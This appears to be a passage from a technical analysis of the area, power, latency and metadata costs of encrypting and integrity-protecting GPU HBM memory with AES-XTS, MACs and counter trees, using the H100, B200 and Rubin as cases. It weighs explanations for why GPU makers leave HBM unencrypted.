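A pipelined AES engine that accepts a 16-byte block every clock cycle handles 24 GB/s at 1.5 GHz. This speed is realistic, since Altera's *Symmetric Cryptographic Accelerator Hard IP* describes an AES engine for programmable chips that handles 200 gigabits per second, or 25 GB/s.

At 24 GB/s per engine, encrypting memory at full bandwidth would take 140 engines for the H100's 3.35 TB/s and 334 for the B200's 8 TB/s. Rubin would need 917 at the 22 TB/s NVIDIA first gave, or 800 at the 19.2 TB/s it now lists. The number has risen quickly because HBM has become faster. ServeTheHome lists up to 460 GB/s for a stack of HBM2E and 3.3 TB/s for a stack of HBM4, so one fast HBM4 stack would need almost as many engines as an H100.

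XTS needs extra AES engines to compute its tweaks, which take one AES operation per memory access. When a GPU reads a 32-byte sector, which holds two AES blocks, the tweak adds 50% to the AES work. For a 64-byte access, it adds 25%.

Reads and writes also need different circuits, because XTS decryption runs AES backwards. HBM uses the same wires for both, so their combined traffic can't exceed the memory bandwidth, but a GPU may read at full speed for a while and then write at full speed. Synopsys' *Securing Every Memory Path* describes a commercial memory encryption product with independent read and write engines for this kind of traffic. A cautious designer would make each set of engines large enough for the full bandwidth. Including tweaks for 32-byte sectors, the total is 2.5 engines for every 24 GB/s, or 349 for the H100 and 2,292 for Rubin at 22 TB/s.

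Counter mode needs fewer AES engines. It only runs AES in the encryption direction, so the same engine can generate pads for both reads and writes. The address is part of the input used to generate each pad, so no separate tweak is needed.

Chip designers can buy much of this hardware ready-made. Synopsys' *Memory Security and Ultra High-Performance AES-XTS Encryption/Decryption* advertises an engine that processes up to 4,096 bits per cycle and works with HBM controllers. At 1 GHz, the widest version would process 512 GB/s, so 43 of them could decrypt 22 TB/s.

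### Chip area and power

In 2020, Zuo and colleagues called it "ruinously costly" to add more encryption engines to a GPU's memory controllers, and said that less than 10% of a chip is left for those controllers. Each of their engines handles 8 GB/s and takes up 1.4 square millimetres, so an H100 would need 419 of them, covering 587 square millimetres, to encrypt at full memory bandwidth. That is about 72% of the 814 square millimetres NVIDIA gives for the whole chip, so on these figures encryption would have been infeasible.

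Newer circuits are far smaller. *The QARMAv2 Family of Tweakable Block Ciphers* (2023), by Avanzi, Banik and colleagues, compares ciphers in a 5-nanometre process, the same generation as the H100's. A version of AES-256 designed for speed took 0.0062 square millimetres and completed all 14 rounds in 2.5 nanoseconds. Running it at 1.5 GHz would require splitting it into four or five stages with registers between them, which would add some area. Without those registers, 349 engines would take 2.2 square millimetres.

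An earlier paper, Avanzi's *The QARMA Block Cipher Family* (2017), gives 0.0055 square millimetres for a pipelined AES-256 circuit in a 7-nanometre process, in which one round takes 1.58 nanoseconds. If each round is one pipeline stage, an engine handles about 10 GB/s, and the H100 needs 827 engines. Together they take 4.6 square millimetres, less than 0.6% of the chip.

Counting transistors gives a similar result. The 7-nanometre engine has about 101,000 logic gates, and *The Secure Machine* (2018) uses an average of four transistors per gate. At that ratio, Rubin's 2,292 engines would have about 930 million transistors, or 1.2% of the 80 billion in an H100.

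Power is harder to estimate because the figure depends on how much of the surrounding circuit it includes. In *VLSI design of Advanced-Features AES CryptoProcessor*, Nannipieri, Di Matteo and colleagues describe a 7-nanometre design that encrypts 23.31 gigabits per second with AES-256. The AES core draws 6.46 milliwatts, and the logic for XTS, GCM and seven other modes draws another 10.90 milliwatts. Dividing power by speed gives 0.28 picojoules per bit for the core alone and 0.74 with the mode logic.

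Other published figures show how much the manufacturing process matters.

| Source | Process | Energy per bit |
|---|---|---|
| *The Secure Machine*, citing an AES-128 circuit | 130 nm | 37.5 pJ |
| Mathew, Sheikh and colleagues (2011), in *53 Gbps native GF(24)2 composite-field AES-encrypt/decrypt accelerator*, AES-256 | 45 nm | 3.3 pJ |
| *Tessera* (2026), AES-256 | 28 nm | 0.5 pJ |
| Nannipieri and colleagues, AES-256 | 7 nm | 0.28–0.74 pJ |

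In this comparison, only the figure from Mathew and colleagues, who worked on an Intel design, was measured on a manufactured circuit. *Tessera* projects its figure from earlier results, and that figure looks optimistic for such an old process.

The H100's memory moves 26.8 trillion bits per second. With half as much work again for tweaks, the 7-nanometre figures give

26.8 × 10¹² bits/s × 0.42 to 1.12 pJ/bit ≈ 11 to 30 W

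NVIDIA rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so XTS would use 1.6% to 4.3% of that when the memory runs at full bandwidth. The table repeats the calculation for faster memory. The lower area figure comes from the 5-nanometre circuit and the higher from the 7-nanometre circuit.

| Memory bandwidth | Engines for data in one direction | With tweaks and separate reads and writes | Area | Power at full bandwidth |
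|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.35 TB/s (H100) | 140 | 349 | 2–5 mm² | 11–30 W |
| 8 TB/s (B200) | 334 | 834 | 5–11 mm² | 27–72 W |
| 22 TB/s (Rubin, first figure) | 917 | 2,292 | 14–30 mm² | 73–197 W |

Encryption would therefore need little chip area even on Rubin. Thirty square millimetres is 3.7% of an H100-sized chip, and Rubin's package has two large compute chips.

Power is a more serious problem. In a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, the encryption engines would draw 5 to 14 kilowatts. Rubin's newer manufacturing process should reduce this, but the estimate leaves out clock wiring and idle engines, which would add to it. Customers who don't need encryption could avoid most of the power draw, since engines like the ones Synopsys sells have a bypass mode, but they would still pay for the chip area.

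### Where the 11% estimate comes from

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes hardware that would let AI developers prove how they use their chips. It gives a very different estimate, that encrypting all of an H100's HBM traffic would take about 11% of the GPU's power.

They start by counting operations. AES-256 has 14 rounds, and each round has four steps: it replaces every byte using a fixed table, moves bytes to new positions, mixes groups of four bytes, and XORs in part of the key. That makes 56 operations for each byte of data, which they round to 50. They add half as much again for GCM's integrity check and arrive at 75. They then divide by the number of 8-bit operations that the H100 can perform per second:

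3 × 10¹² bytes/s × 75 operations/byte ÷ 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations/s ≈ 11%

The result is the share of the H100's arithmetic capacity that encryption would use if one step of AES required as much circuitry as one 8-bit multiplication or addition. In dedicated hardware, it requires much less. Moving bytes to new positions takes only wires, and adding the key takes one XOR gate per bit.

An H100 that uses 700 watts for 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second spends 0.35 picojoules on each. The assumed 75 operations per byte therefore take 26.5 picojoules, or 3.3 per bit. This happens to match what Mathew and colleagues measured in 2011, so the estimate is about right for engines built with the technology of that time. At the 0.74 picojoules per bit that Nannipieri and colleagues report, including the logic for GCM, encrypting the same traffic would take 18 watts, or 2.6% of the H100's power.

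Petrie and Aarne present their 11% figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate and say that dedicated hardware might do better. They also suggest that GPU programs could encrypt data before writing it to HBM. Software encryption would probably be much slower than the 11% figure implies, because most of the H100's 8-bit arithmetic capacity is in matrix-multiplication units, which cannot look up bytes in a table.

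The factor of 75 includes the work of computing MACs but not the memory traffic to store and fetch them.

### Lighter ciphers

A cipher designed for memory could reduce the encryption engine's overhead further. QARMA takes the address as a direct input, so it doesn't need a second encryption for the tweak. Its structure is almost symmetric, so the same circuit can encrypt and decrypt with only a small change to the key. Arm already uses a version with 64-bit blocks to protect pointers in its processors.

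In a 5-nanometre comparison by Avanzi and colleagues, the 256-bit version of QARMAv2 occupied 0.0038 square millimetres and took 1.4 nanoseconds, while AES-256 occupied 0.0062 square millimetres and took 2.5 nanoseconds. Because QARMAv2 needs no tweak engines and can encrypt and decrypt with the same circuit, Rubin would need 3.5 square millimetres instead of 14.

The power saving would matter more. In a 15-nanometre process, the QARMAv2 circuit drew 13 milliwatts and the AES-256 circuit drew 49. QARMAv2 would also eliminate the tweak encryptions, so if the same ratio held on Rubin, the cipher's share of the power would fall from 73 watts to about 13.

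QARMAv2's drawback is that cryptographers have studied it for only a few years. *Cryptanalysis of QARMAv2*, one of the first outside analyses, reports significantly better results than the designers' own for one type of attack. Such results apply to versions with fewer rounds and don't break the full cipher, but they show that its analysis is still at an early stage. Many customers also require certified cryptography, which in practice means AES. A GPU maker has little reason to risk using QARMAv2 if its chip can accommodate the overhead of AES, as the H100 at least could.

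### Latency

The slow 7-nanometre AES-256 circuit takes 22 nanoseconds, and the fast 5-nanometre one takes 2.5 nanoseconds plus the delay of its registers. If a read from HBM takes 500 nanoseconds, encryption makes it 4.4% longer with the slow circuit and at least 0.5% longer with the fast one.

A GPU can hide this delay by keeping more requests in progress. To sustain 22 TB/s with the slower circuit, it would need 484 KB of data in flight on top of the 11 MB it already needs. If it couldn't keep more requests in progress, its bandwidth would fall by 4%. These figures are consistent with the simulations, in which a much longer delay of 160 cycles slowed programs by 5.9%.

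Counter mode's ability to hide the AES delay therefore helps a GPU little, and XTS is the natural choice for a GPU that needs only confidentiality.

### MACs: little computation, a lot of traffic

Calculating a MAC takes little hardware. Avanzi and colleagues describe a method that encrypts each 8-byte piece of a line with a small version of QARMAv2, XORs the results and keeps up to 32 bits as the MAC. One circuit takes up 0.0007 square millimetres and has a delay of 0.6 nanoseconds, so it could process one piece per cycle at 1.5 GHz. Handling 22 TB/s would take 1,834 circuits, with a total area of 1.3 square millimetres. Avanzi and colleagues say such short MACs should deter attacks but not prevent them with certainty.

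Storage and traffic are the larger overheads. An 8-byte MAC adds 12.5% to a 64-byte line and 25% to a 32-byte sector, so protecting 80 GiB of data would take another 10 or 20 GiB. An H100's memory can't be expanded, so the MACs would have to share its 80 GB with the data.

| One 8-byte MAC for every | Left for data on an 80 GB GPU | Extra traffic for a long sequential read | Total traffic for an isolated 32-byte read |
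|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bytes | 64 GB | 25% | 64 bytes |
| 64 bytes | 71 GB | 12.5% | 96 bytes |
| 128 bytes | 75 GB | 6.25% | 160 bytes |

The last column assumes that HBM delivers at least 32 bytes at a time. With one MAC per sector, the GPU has to fetch 32 bytes of data and 32 bytes of MACs, but it uses only 8 bytes of the MACs. With larger blocks, it also has to fetch the rest of the block.

A language model with 70 GB of weights no longer fits in the H100's memory if every sector has its own MAC. With one MAC for every 128 bytes, the model fits, and generating each token takes only about 6% longer because the GPU reads the weights in long runs. With the same layout, a program that looks up single values at random would need five times the memory traffic.

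For the language model, one MAC per 4 KB, as in the adaptive GPU design, would add only 0.2% to the traffic.

### The spare bits in HBM

Carrying MACs in the memory's error-correction bits, as TDX does, could avoid this traffic. Yitbarek and Austin combined this with compact counters and cut metadata on a processor from about 22% of the data to about 2%.

HBM also has spare bits. HBM2 allows 8 for every 64 bits of data, or 8 bytes per 64-byte line. An 8-byte MAC would use them all, leaving none for error correction.

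A compromise would be to protect the whole line with one code. The code needs 11 bits to correct any single wrong bit in the line and its MAC, and to detect any two. That leaves 53 bits for the MAC, nearly as many as in the original SGX. But the GPU could then repair only one wrong bit per line, whereas error correction usually works on 8 bytes at a time and can repair one wrong bit in each, or up to eight in a line.

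Synergy's method of rebuilding a failed chip's contents would be hard to apply to HBM. It relies on a server module spreading each line over many chips, whereas an HBM access normally gets all its data from a single chip in the stack. Newer HBM corrects some errors inside the DRAM chips, which could free some of the other error-correction bits for MACs. How many bits a GPU maker could safely give up depends on its reliability targets.

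XTS alone raises none of these problems. The GPU can calculate the error-correction bits from the ciphertext and repair any errors before it decrypts.

### Counters and a tree for 80 GiB

Suppose a GPU with 80 GiB of HBM uses split counters, with one 128-byte counter block for every 16 KiB of data. It then has

80 GiB ÷ 16 KiB = 5,242,880 counter blocks

These take 640 MiB. Each 128-byte node in the tree above them holds sixteen 8-byte hashes, one for each block or node it covers on the level below.

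| Tree level | Nodes | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 327,680 | 40 MiB |
| 2 | 20,480 | 2.5 MiB |
| 3 | 1,280 | 160 KiB |
| 4 | 80 | 10 KiB |
| 5 | 5 | 640 bytes |
| 6, on the chip | 1 | 128 bytes |

The whole tree takes 43 MiB, and the tree and counters together add 0.8% to the space the data takes. Less compact designs need much more. *The Secure Machine*, for example, puts counters and a tree at about 16% of memory with settings it describes as common. With split counters, the MACs take far more space than all the other metadata combined.

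A long sequential read adds traffic in about the same proportion, because the GPU uses each counter block for 16 KiB of data before it needs the next. One MAC per 128-byte line adds 6.25% to the traffic, and the counters and tree bring the increase to 7.1%.

Even though the tree is small, an isolated read can require much more metadata than data. If none of the metadata is cached, the GPU fetches 32 bytes of data, 32 bytes of MACs, a 128-byte counter block and five 128-byte tree nodes, for a total of 832 bytes, or 26 times the data requested. Keeping levels 2 to 6 of the tree on the chip would take only 2.7 MiB and reduce the total to 320 bytes, still ten times the data. Keeping level 1 there too would reduce it to 192 bytes, but the tree would then occupy most of a cache the size of the H100's 50 MB second-level cache.

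This difference between sequential and scattered reads explains why simulated slowdowns varied so widely by program, and why the adaptive GPU design avoided most of the overhead. Hua and colleagues point out that an accelerator using MgX needs no metadata caches, so its extra chip area is mainly the cryptographic engines.

The memory can also do some of the cryptographic work. *SecDDR* (2022) treats the connection between processor and memory as a link with two trusted ends that count their exchanges, so the design needs no integrity tree. It puts AES engines only in the memory module's error-correction chips and estimates that they increase the power of DDR5 memory by less than 5%.

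HBM seems well suited to this, because every stack already has a layer of logic at the bottom. But the memory maker would have to build the engines, and the customer would have to trust that the stack hadn't been altered. The method also stores a MAC with each line, so the processor would detect data altered inside the DRAM chips, but it would miss an old line put back with its old MAC.

### Four explanations for plaintext HBM

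The table uses these estimates to assess the possible reasons GPU makers leave HBM unencrypted. It shows how strong each reason is for rejecting each level of protection.

| Explanation | XTS alone | With MACs | With MACs, counters and a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of engines | weak for the H100, moderate for Rubin because of power | about the same | about the same, plus metadata caches |
| Metadata traffic | none | moderate for sequential reads, strong for scattered ones | strong unless the GPU adapts to the program |
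| Lost error correction | none | strong if MACs use the spare bits, otherwise none | the same as with MACs |
| Attacker judged unlikely | strong | strong | strong |

Metadata traffic and lost error correction are good reasons to leave integrity and replay protection out of a general-purpose GPU. They don't explain why HBM is unencrypted, because XTS needs no metadata and doesn't use the error-correction bits. The objection that encryption would use too much HBM bandwidth therefore applies only to designs that add MACs or counters, or whose engines are too slow for the memory.

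Of the three technical reasons, only the area and power needed for engines applies to XTS. On the H100, the engines would take less than 1% of the chip's area and a few per cent of its power. NVIDIA accepts a comparable overhead on the RTX PRO 6000, whose GDDR7 bandwidth would need 67 engines in one direction, about half as many as the H100's HBM. The estimate leaves out design and testing time, a separate constraint that could have mattered for Hopper because its confidential mode was already late.

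The remaining explanation is that GPU makers don't expect anyone to tap connections inside the package. It applies equally to all three levels, because GPU makers have no reason to accept even a small overhead to stop an attack they don't expect. NVIDIA's engineers gave the same reason for Hopper.

NVIDIA encrypted PCIe first, then NVLink and GDDR7, and probably still leaves HBM in plaintext. This order fits the explanation that HBM is unencrypted because it is the least exposed of the four. But the order is weaker evidence than it seems, because HBM is also the fastest and needs the most encryption engines. A company that considered only area and power might have chosen the same order. The H100 estimate helps to separate the two explanations because it shows that XTS would have been practical there.

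For Rubin, they are harder to separate. An extra 73 to 197 watts per GPU is a lot of power for a feature that many customers would never switch on, and a company might reject it even if it took attacks on HBM somewhat seriously. It might also doubt how much XTS would achieve, since an attacker who had reached the wires inside the package could still spot repeated values and replay old data. Stopping that would take counters and replay protection, which, with a tree in HBM, would again add the metadata traffic that XTS avoids.
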